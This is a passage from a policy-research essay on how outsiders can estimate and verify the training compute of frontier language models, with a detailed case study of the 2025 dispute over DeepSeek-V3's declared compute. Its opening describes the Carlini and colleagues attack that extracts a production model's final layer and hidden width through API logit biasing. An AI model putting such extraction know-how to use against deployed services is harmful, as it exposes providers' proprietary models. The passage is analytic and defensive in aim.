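*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gave the most exact result, a way to find a model's width from its outputs. A model's last step turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the length of that list is the width, or hidden dimension. In K3 the width is 7,168 and the vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, so 7,168 numbers determine all 160,000 scores. After an observer has collected about 7,168 sets of scores, every further set is a weighted sum of earlier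 ones, and the point at which this starts gives the width.

Commercial interfaces returned only the few highest token scores, but some also let users raise the score of any token they chose. Carlini and colleagues raised tokens in turn until they had the full set of scores. For under 20 dollars, they extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but did not publish it, and estimated that extracting that model's whole last layer would cost under 2,000 dollars. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to defend against the attack, so it is mainly of historical interest. A rival state hiding a training run would also be very unlikely to offer such an interface.

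Even an exact width is a poor guide to a model's size. A conventional model that uses all its parameters has roughly 12 × layers × width² of them. For K3, which has 93 layers, this formula would give 57 billion parameters, about half its active parameters and 2 per cent of its total. Kimi K2 has the same width as K3 but less than a third as many active parameters. An observer who can only use a model through an interface also wouldn't know how many layers it has.

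Speed gives a rougher estimate. To produce a token, the chips must read the active parameters from memory, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes per parameter × N)

A model's speed on given hardware therefore limits how many active parameters it can have. But outsiders have to guess the hardware and the number format. K3's weights take about half a byte each, so an observer who assumed one byte would set the limit on N at half its correct value. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more chips, and spreading a model over more chips multiplies the available bandwidth. Some providers also use a small model to draft several tokens at once for the large one to check, which lets the service generate text faster than the formula allows.

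Price is easier to observe, and it reflects both the developer's costs and its profit margin. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He warned that he could easily be wrong by a factor of 2, and neither company has published its model's parameter count.

Moonshot has published K3's active parameter count, so outside estimates of it can be checked. K2 cost $2.50 per million output tokens at launch and K3 costs $15, six times as much. Scaling K2's 32 billion active parameters by the same factor gives 192 billion, nearly twice the true number. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated 50 billion before the weights came out, about half the true number. These are only two estimates for one model, but they missed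 by about a factor of 2 in opposite directions. In a forum discussion of *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, a commenter who questioned another's figure of 650 billion active parameters wrote that Anthropic's prices showed only that its Fable model was roughly twice the size of Opus. Even that ratio assumes that Anthropic's margins on the two models are similar.

A third approach estimates a model's size from the facts it has memorized. A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but it has to store a fact such as the birthplace of a minor official, and storage takes parameters. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much small models retained after training on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when they had seen each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they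 had seen it 100 times. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, stored about 3.6 bits per parameter.

To use such results on a closed model, a tester would ask open models of known size a set of obscure questions, fit a curve of accuracy against parameters, and use the closed model's accuracy to estimate its size from the curve. The bits-per-parameter figures give a reason to expect such a curve, but they range from 1 to 3.6, so the same stored knowledge could imply sizes that differ by a factor of 3.6. The number of times a model has seen a fact in training is also especially variable and uncertain for obscure facts. A developer could remove trivia from the training data, which would make the model seem smaller, or connect it to a search engine, which would make it seem much larger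 than it is.

Recall also tends to give the wrong N. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a mixture-of-experts model using under 9 per cent of its parameters on each token stored only 1.3 times less than a conventional model of the same total size. The amount a model can recall therefore depends mostly on its total parameters, while 6ND uses the active ones. The two counts differ by a factor of 27 for K3 and about 31 for K2. An observer could perhaps estimate total parameters from recall and active parameters from speed, but would still lack D. If N and D are each uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of 4 either way, a sixteenfold range.

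### Checking the estimate against the hardware

When a developer does supply a token count, observers can compare it with a second calculation that uses neither N nor D:

F ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware calculation often depends on a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware calculation for regulation, because developers are less protective of chip counts than of their architecture and data.

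The two results should roughly agree, since they describe the same run. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work that found differences of at most a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. Their threshold for non-compliance is a tenfold difference, well above that. To look further, a regulator can ask for the inputs behind each figure. Outsiders applied a similar comparison to DeepSeek-V3 in the 2025 dispute.

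Solar Open shows how an apparently honest developer can fall outside the twofold range. Upstage planned to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, using 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and the finished model has 12 billion active parameters. The parameter rule gives 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. A B200's peak is about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training, so 90 days at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation would give between 2.5 × 10^24 and 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times as much. This gap isn't suspicious, because the run may have finished early and mixture-of-experts models often run at lower utilisation. A utilisation of 17 per cent would close the gap entirely, though if Upstage had used an 8-bit format, both the peak and the gap would double. A regulator that treated every ratio above 2 as cheating would often accuse developers who had only used their chips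 inefficiently.

The check catches mistakes and developers who alter one number but forget the other, but it can't catch a consistent falsehood, because the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations. Suppose the invented state really used 10^26 FLOP to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, this would take 90 days on about 32,500 H100 chips. The state declares 3.3 trillion tokens and 3,250 chips, so both calculations give 10^25 FLOP. If inspectors already know about all the chips, the state can admit to using them and say that the run took nine days.

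Open weights make the tenfold lie harder, because the state can't also understate N. For a model with 500 billion active parameters, the declared 3.3 trillion tokens would be fewer than 7 per active parameter, whereas Llama 3.1 405B had about 39 and Kimi K2 nearly 500. Experts would at least ask why anyone had trained so large a model on so little text. A threefold lie would be much safer, because 11 trillion tokens would be 22 per parameter, a plausible figure close to Chinchilla's ratio of 20. If the weights are secret, the state can declare any N it likes and make even the tenfold lie look ordinary.

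To expose a consistent lie, an inspector needs a figure that the developer did not provide. Erben and colleagues suggest getting one from cloud companies, which record how many chips each customer rents and for how long. Those records set an upper limit on the size of a run, but a developer can split the work among several companies, and the records are less reliable when the cloud company and the developer are closely tied. A government hiding its own training run could presumably have both give the same answer. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors re-run part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, which would test the declaration against the computation itself. They call such a facility "a tall order", and inspectors using it would need access to code and data, which capability-based inference was supposed to make unnecessary.

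## The 2025 dispute over DeepSeek's training compute

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released with open weights in December 2024, closely resembles the invented case. V3 scored 59 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 50 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 65 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its next model. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates of training compute for the two American models average 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, about eleven times the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of the training run DeepSeek described.

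In January 2025, several prominent people suggested that DeepSeek was hiding something. Anyone who believed that scores like DeepSeek's required more compute than the company reported had reason to think so. No inspector could investigate, and outsiders had only the published weights, the company's own figures and some scattered knowledge of its chips.

### What DeepSeek declared

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training took about 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so it accounts for 2.66 million chip-hours of the total, and later stages account for the rest.

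Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China at first. According to *Worth Knowing*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Nvidia developed the chip for the Chinese market to comply with the American export controls of October 2022, and the Commerce Department restricted it a year later. An H800 does the arithmetic used in AI training as fast as an H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China, but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed.

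DeepSeek also stated that the $5.576 million covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It made no claim about how much compute that earlier work used. Many readers missed the exclusion. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warned against taking the number as the full cost, and carries a correction acknowledging that DeepSeek had already given the same warning.

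### The accusations of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, which it had made by training V3 further. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost users $2.20 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent in a day, reducing its market value by some $600 billion, as investors wondered whether AI developers would still need so many chips.

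By then, public discussion had wrongly attributed V3's cost to R1. Fortune (2025), for instance, wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have developed R1 in a few months for only $6 million, but DeepSeek had not yet published any cost for R1.

The best-known accusation came from Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. Fortune (2025) reported that he told CNBC his "understanding" was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously". Neither man offered evidence. Nvidia, which had an interest in denying that banned chips were reaching China, said DeepSeek's work was "fully" compliant with the controls, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek’s Breakthrough Is “Fully” Compliant With US Export Restrictions*.

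Wang was alleging a breach of export controls. His claim could be true even if every number in the V3 report was also true, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train a particular model on 2,048 others. The claim would cast doubt on V3's declared compute only if DeepSeek had used the hidden chips for V3. If all 50,000 had run for the same 55 days at the same speed per chip as the declared run, they would have performed about 8 × 10^25 operations. That is twice Epoch's estimate for GPT-4o, so even an observer who fully trusted the benchmark method would not have needed most of those chips to explain V3's performance.

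### Checking the hours against the arithmetic

Because the weights are public, anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters. The parameter rule then gives the number of operations:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The declared 2.66 million chip-hours are 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about 989 trillion operations per second, so utilisation was about 35 per cent, which is ordinary for a large run.

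Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), and about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That also works out to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek used a small fraction of Meta's chip-hours because its model needed a small fraction of the operations, and it claimed no unusual speed from its hardware.

If anything, one might have expected DeepSeek's training to run faster. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's peak speed, but it reached only about 17 per cent of that peak. Epoch AI's estimate in January 2025 was 23 per cent, because it assumed a slower version of the H800. It found no evidence of under-reporting. It thought DeepSeek's figures were, if anything, high for such a model, and that the run's high cost was what needed explaining.

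Communication between chips is probably what slowed V3's training. DeepSeek spread the model's experts over many chips, so at nearly every layer each token's data had to travel to eight experts and back. Epoch estimates that the outward trips in the forward pass alone would have taken more than 11 days over the main network. With the return trips and the backward pass, the total could have exceeded the 55 days that the whole run took. DeepSeek reduced the delay by computing while data was in transit and by steering tokens towards experts that were close together.

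*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), published by DeepSeek's engineers a few months later, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the original declaration. The paper also reports 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the parameter rule, mainly because the rule omits attention. The higher count raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilisation to 39 per cent of the 16-bit peak. These figures are consistent with each other, but all of them come from DeepSeek.

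### What the arithmetic could not exclude

Given V3's size and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the check sets a physical minimum on the number of chip-hours. A chip running continuously at its 16-bit peak would complete the 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 920,000 hours, and at its 8-bit peak in about 460,000. The check would therefore have exposed a declaration of 300,000 hours as false. A declaration of 1.5 million would have implied 62 per cent of the 16-bit peak, or 31 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Experts might have doubted that figure, but they could not have called it impossible. This means DeepSeek could have left out more than a million hours without the check detecting it.

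The token count is a bigger weakness because outsiders cannot verify it, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei noted in a footnote to an essay that month. If DeepSeek had really used 45 trillion tokens, the run would have reached 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and taken about 8.1 million chip-hours at the same speed. DeepSeek could then have divided both the tokens and the hours by about three and published the figures it did, and the calculated utilisation would still have been 35 per cent. Epoch considers the reported 14.8 trillion reasonable and in line with other models of this scale, but this does not verify the figure.

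Still, the open weights limit how much such a lie could explain. With 37 billion active parameters, a run of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, the level that the benchmark estimates suggest, would have needed about 167 trillion tokens. That is more than ten times the data for Llama 3.1 405B and more than five times the 30.5 trillion that Moonshot later reported for Kimi K2.5. Even the hypothetical 45 trillion tokens would leave V3 with little more than a quarter of the estimated compute. Hidden tokens alone are therefore a poor explanation for the elevenfold gap. Most of it must come from something else, such as better methods, errors in the estimates for the American models, or help from another model. (OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which is a separate allegation from hidden compute.)

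V3's known size and a generous limit on its training tokens therefore give a rough ceiling on the compute used for the final run, which the utilisation check alone cannot provide. The ceiling excludes compute used for experiments, generating training material or another model that helped to train V3.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Epoch attributed the gap to better methods. It cited Llama 3 70B, which used about twice as much compute as V3 but did significantly worse on benchmarks. V3 had architectural improvements that Llama 3 lacked, and Epoch suspected that V3's training data was also better. The comparison shows that two open models can differ greatly in efficiency, but it doesn't establish how much of an advantage DeepSeek should have had over OpenAI or Anthropic.

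In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by the equivalent of a factor of 2 in training cost, which he thought was generous to DeepSeek. Combining the two factors, he concluded that it would have been "totally normal" for V3 to cost about eight times less to train than those models.

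The same factor applies only roughly to compute, because Amodei was writing about cost. Dividing the benchmark estimate of 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP by 8 gives 4.6 × 10^24. DeepSeek's run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter rule and 3.7 × 10^24 by its engineers' fuller count. The remaining difference, a factor of 1.4 at most, is smaller than the benchmark method's average error, so on these assumptions hidden training is not needed to explain why the benchmark estimate was higher.

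But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Amodei says that his team's 2020 estimate was about 1.68-fold a year, and that progress has probably sped up a lot since. With a rate of 1.68 instead of 4, the expected compute for V3 would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times what DeepSeek declared, and an inspector might reasonably have asked for an explanation.

Amodei was also an interested party. He runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wanted to show that V3's low cost was no argument against export controls, so he had a motive to call V3 unremarkable. He had less reason to accept DeepSeek's number, but he took it at face value while noting that nobody could be completely sure of it. He denied that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost far less than billions to train.

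### The run, the fleet and the company's spending

On 31 January the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates*, the most detailed outside account of DeepSeek's resources. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, not 50,000 H100s. Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. They put the fleet at about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two used them for trading, serving customers, research and training.

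Amodei, who had spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews, corrected this in his essay. The type of chip matters for export controls because only the H100s had been illegal to sell to China throughout. He concluded that if DeepSeek had any H100s, somebody must have smuggled them. That would be serious for the American government, but it would not change how many operations went into training V3.

The cost figures caused even more confusion. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate, and they called the $6 million headline wrong. Their estimates describe something different from the $5.576 million figure, so the gap between them isn't evidence that DeepSeek lied.

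| Figure | Whose | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2.79 million chip-hours, $5.576 million | DeepSeek | V3's final training run, at an assumed rent |
| About 50,000 H100s | Alexandr Wang | Chips the company has |
| About 50,000 Hopper chips of several types | Patel and colleagues | Chips available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer for all purposes |
| $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | All the servers |
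| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Running the servers |
| A few tens of millions of dollars | Amodei | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The estimates of Patel and colleagues are compatible with DeepSeek's. If the 50,000 chips run constantly for four years and the $944 million operating cost covers the same period, hardware and operation together cost about $1.45 per chip-hour, counting the hardware at $1.6 billion. DeepSeek assumed a higher rate of $2. V3 was cheap by this measure because its training used about 4 per cent of the chips for less than two months. Patel and colleagues say that the $6 million covers the chips used in the pre-training run and should not be treated as the cost of the whole effort, and DeepSeek had written nearly the same thing.

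None of the other figures in the table contradicts the V3 declaration, because none is a claim that the run itself took more chips, hours or tokens than DeepSeek declared. Some financial analysts doubted DeepSeek's account, and the investment bank JMP titled a note "Is DeepSeek a DeepFake or Real?", but those who publicly accused DeepSeek gave no figure of their own for the run.

The size of the fleet affects how much training DeepSeek could have hidden. If it had 20,000 H100s and H800s, they could supply about 175 million chip-hours a year, of which V3's declared training used 1.6 per cent. The hypothetical run on 45 trillion tokens would have needed about 6,200 chips for 55 days, well within such a fleet. The rest of the capacity could also have gone to experiments. Zhao and colleagues describe testing the 8-bit format on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for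 V3, and Patel and colleagues write that the new attention method took several months to develop. DeepSeek has never published how much compute this work took, and nobody outside the company knows. A treaty that required states to declare development compute would have needed that figure.

Zhao and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek designed the network for V3's cluster to connect up to 16,384 chips but deployed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This fits the declared 2,048, but outsiders can infer little from it about chips in other buildings, and Patel and colleagues believe the fleet was spread over several locations.

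### What R1 cost

R1 was a better test of whether DeepSeek was hiding compute, because critics made a specific prediction about it. The first version of the R1 paper gave no compute figure. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had left it out deliberately, and that any such figure would show that the company had more chips than it had publicly suggested.

DeepSeek supplied the figure later in 2025, in the *Nature* version of the paper. The company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental first model, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. With another 5,000 chip-hours to create training examples, the total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 each. If these figures are right, the critics drew the wrong conclusion from the earlier omission, because R1's extra training needed only a quarter of the chips that DeepSeek had already declared for V3, for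 less than two weeks.

The new number was as easy to misread as the old one, because it leaves out the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on. It also leaves out preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on older A100 chips. Adding V3's final training run brings the total for R1 to about $5.87 million. The $6 million that newspapers wrongly attributed to R1 in January therefore happens to be about right for the two models together.

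The disclosure also allows a rare check of an outside estimate. Epoch AI had put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, a little over three times DeepSeek's figure. That estimate was reasonably close, but Epoch's estimate of the number of operations was much further off. For R1-Zero, Epoch assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step and 64 sample answers to each question, which gave 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. It took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them its biggest source of uncertainty. The later paper gives 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, or about a hundredth as many answers in total.

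With Epoch's other assumptions unchanged, including an average answer of 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero's training comes to only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek reports 101,000 chip-hours for this stage, so the chips would have averaged about 2 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or nearly 4 per cent if the answers were twice as long. Epoch had dismissed a utilisation of around 5 per cent as unrealistic. It greatly overestimated the training compute but also overestimated the chips' utilisation, and the second error offset most of the first in its dollar estimate.

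The earlier estimates of about 20 per cent for R1's post-training share now look much too high. DeepSeek's later figures put all of R1's additional training at about 5 per cent of V3's in chip-hours, and it was probably under 1 per cent in operations (FLOP). The two measures differ because generating answers one token at a time keeps many chips busy while using little of their arithmetic capacity. The conversion from chip-hours to FLOP that worked well for V3's pre-training therefore fails for R1's reasoning training, and a treaty body that counted FLOP would have recorded a very different amount of that training from one that counted chip-hours.

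### What has been established since

The published weights confirm V3's size, and DeepSeek's later papers match its original account of the run's speed and duration. The accusers have not produced evidence of a larger run, but no one outside the company has confirmed the number of training tokens, so we can say only that the declaration is consistent and plausible.

The size of the fleet also remains uncertain. CSET cites Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis for a figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. This matches Patel and colleagues' separate counts of the two types, but it is not independent support because it comes from the same firm. DeepSeek has not published an inventory, and Nvidia's assurance about compliance does not provide one.

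DeepSeek's slow service to customers doesn't reveal how many chips it has. By mid-2025 it was delivering only about 25 tokens per second and often made users wait many seconds for the first one. This might suggest a severe chip shortage, but Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Debrief* that the company chose to run its service this way, grouping many users' requests together so that it could serve them with as few chips as possible and keep the rest for research. A company that reserves most of its chips for training could look the same from outside as one that has few chips.

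Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared hours against a cloud provider's records, but such records would probably not have settled the matter either. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the records of its chips' activity in late 2024 would belong to DeepSeek. The later dispute over Blackwell chips and DeepSeek V4 involved a different kind of evidence, the numerical traces that training hardware can leave in published weights.

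## How fast better methods reduce the compute a capability needs

Amodei's defence of DeepSeek's figures relied on his guess that the cost of a given capability was falling fourfold a year. With his older figure of 1.68-fold, the same declaration looked suspicious. Any accusation that uses premise (3) depends on a similar guess, because observers have to set a limit, k, on how much more efficient the developer's methods could be than the known ones. Researchers' central estimates of how fast methods improve range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year, and none of them measures k directly.

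### What the rates measure

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain from a better training method as the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A method here means everything about training except the amount of compute. If the old method needs F FLOP, the new one needs F/f(F), where f is the gain. For example, if f(10^26) is 10, the new method needs only 10^25 FLOP to match a model that took the old one 10^26. The gain is a function of F because it may differ between small and large runs.

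The published estimates differ in which methods they compare. The field's yearly rate compares leading developers' current methods with the ones they used a year ago. This progress lowers E, the compute that known methods need. A developer's lead, k, compares its methods with everybody else's at the same moment. The catch-up rate is how quickly the minimum compute needed for a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower knows that the capability is achievable, may know how the pioneer achieved it, and can train on the pioneer's outputs.

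A yearly rate gives a rough idea of how large a lead could be. If a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and keeps its discoveries secret, k is the field's gain over six months. That is 1.7 if progress is 3-fold a year, 2.4 if it is 6-fold and 4.5 if it is 20-fold. All three are well below the 10 that would clear the state in the invented case.

Real developers can differ by more than that. In their 2025 benchmark paper, Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A month of general progress is too little to explain that gap. Their index also puts GPT-5 0.14 units ahead, which is equivalent to another factor of 2.3 in compute at the average Llama slope. So OpenAI's k relative to xAI was about 5, and possibly above 10, in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's k would have been smaller relative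 to a more efficient rival, so observers should compare a suspect with the most efficient developer they know about, not with the average one.

### The main estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard historical estimate. The 2025 benchmark paper gives a newer one, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) gives the highest. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three and adds an overall guess.

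| Estimate | Models | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 across model families |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 across capability levels |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 2023–2025 | 57-fold | as above |
| MIRI, overall guess | – | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
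| Epoch AI, overall guess | – | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

The 2024 paper fitted a scaling law to more than 200 results of language models on two standard collections of text. The law allows for better methods as well as larger models, and the fit showed that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. The table uses the paper's interval of 5 to 14 months, but Epoch AI reports a much wider one, 1.5 to 64 months, from a recalculation with updated data. The fit also falsely assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

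The 2025 paper derives its 6-fold annual rate from its equation linking capability C to compute F, C = s · ln F + b. Among frontier models, b, the quality of the methods, rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing this by the average slope s, 0.168, and taking the exponential gives 5.9. But that average comes from the same twelve Llama models that made the conversion from capability to compute so uncertain. The slope from Llama 2 gives a 4-fold rate, and the smaller slope from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold rate, because if compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues got only 2.7-fold when they fitted the slope to all models with known compute.

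Scher's analysis for MIRI used a simpler method. He took capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and compute figures mostly from Epoch AI's database. For each of several score thresholds, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line showed the compute needed falling 16-fold a year. When he weighted the thresholds by his own judgement, the estimate was 57-fold a year.

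One of his checks compares two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small reasoning model, came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute. At a 60-fold yearly rate, that reduction in compute should take 7.1 months.

The individual lines are very noisy. At a score of 45 the compute fell 30,000-fold a year, and at 50 it fell 2.1-fold. This is partly because the method always selects the lowest compute figure, so any underestimate in the database is likely to end up on the line. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold because the database had wrong figures for a couple of models.

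In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 benchmark paper, objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and a mean of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still doubted the method, but he forecast a 13-fold reduction for the following year, much closer to Scher's guess than to the historical 3-fold.

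### Why the estimates differ

The 2024 paper covers only pre-training. The two newer estimates use benchmarks, which post-training also improves, and their data include reasoning models. MIRI scores those models at their highest reasoning effort but leaves out the compute they use to answer and, generally, the compute used to post-train them. Some of the compute that appears to be saved is therefore used in post-training or answering instead. Developers may also have become better at preparing models for popular benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

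How fast the compute requirement falls depends heavily on the level of capability chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 per cent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, or about 3-fold a year. For 88 per cent, close to the best result at the time, it halved every 0.67 months, equivalent to about 250,000-fold a year. The first model to reach a difficult target may do so by using a very large amount of compute, and the next few can then reach it with far less. Such a fast rate is unlikely to last a year, but an inspector assessing a capability only a few months old would be working in the period when it applies.

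Agreement among several of the lower figures is little reason to trust them, because they may not measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three often-quoted halving times of 8, 6 (Amodei's fourfold a year) and 7½ months, and argues that two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

A comparison of two models supports at least a moderate rate of reduction. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, but does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that this implies a 2- to 5-fold reduction each year in the compute needed for a given capability.

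### Which innovations produced the gains

All these estimates attribute to better methods any gains that compute can't explain. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual innovations behind the gains. They trained a small model of 3.6 million parameters, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Rescaling the signals before each layer's computation instead of after reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A newer rule for adjusting the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order by 1.44, and a newer function inside each layer by 1.17.

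These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate factors, including the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), gives 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9. An observer who estimated k by multiplying the gains that a laboratory reports in its papers would probably set it too high. Including other researchers' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total to about 76. The 2024 paper implies a gain of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

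Most of the missing gain may come from innovations that help more as runs get larger. Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

L − L₀ = A / F^α

The scaling exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Its advantage in compute efficiency roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold within the study's experiments. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the study's figure for compute budgets in 2023, the advantage of early transformers over LSTMs is 352-fold.

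The other large gain came from the Chinchilla result. Developers who followed OpenAI's earlier scaling rule made their models too large and trained them on too little text, which wasted a larger share of compute as runs grew. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, correcting this mistake reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The other improvements they included together give a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88 per cent of it.

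However, the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating across about four orders of magnitude to the 2023 budget. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 per cent either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still match the experiments at 10^16 FLOP. The two large innovations remain dominant across that range, so the conclusion that scale matters is more reliable than the total.

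Better data is the main rival explanation. Beren Millidge argues for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), while granting that new designs and optimisers have recently begun to contribute more. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han compared model recipes, from GPT-2 to the recent OLMo-2, and training datasets, from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens to a heavily filtered modern one. The data made the larger difference, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues did not test data themselves, but they cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, although its creators claimed a 10-fold gain for their own new one. Gains from data are more of a problem for premise (3) than gains from model design, because published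 weights reveal a model's design but not its training data.

### What scale-dependence means for a small developer

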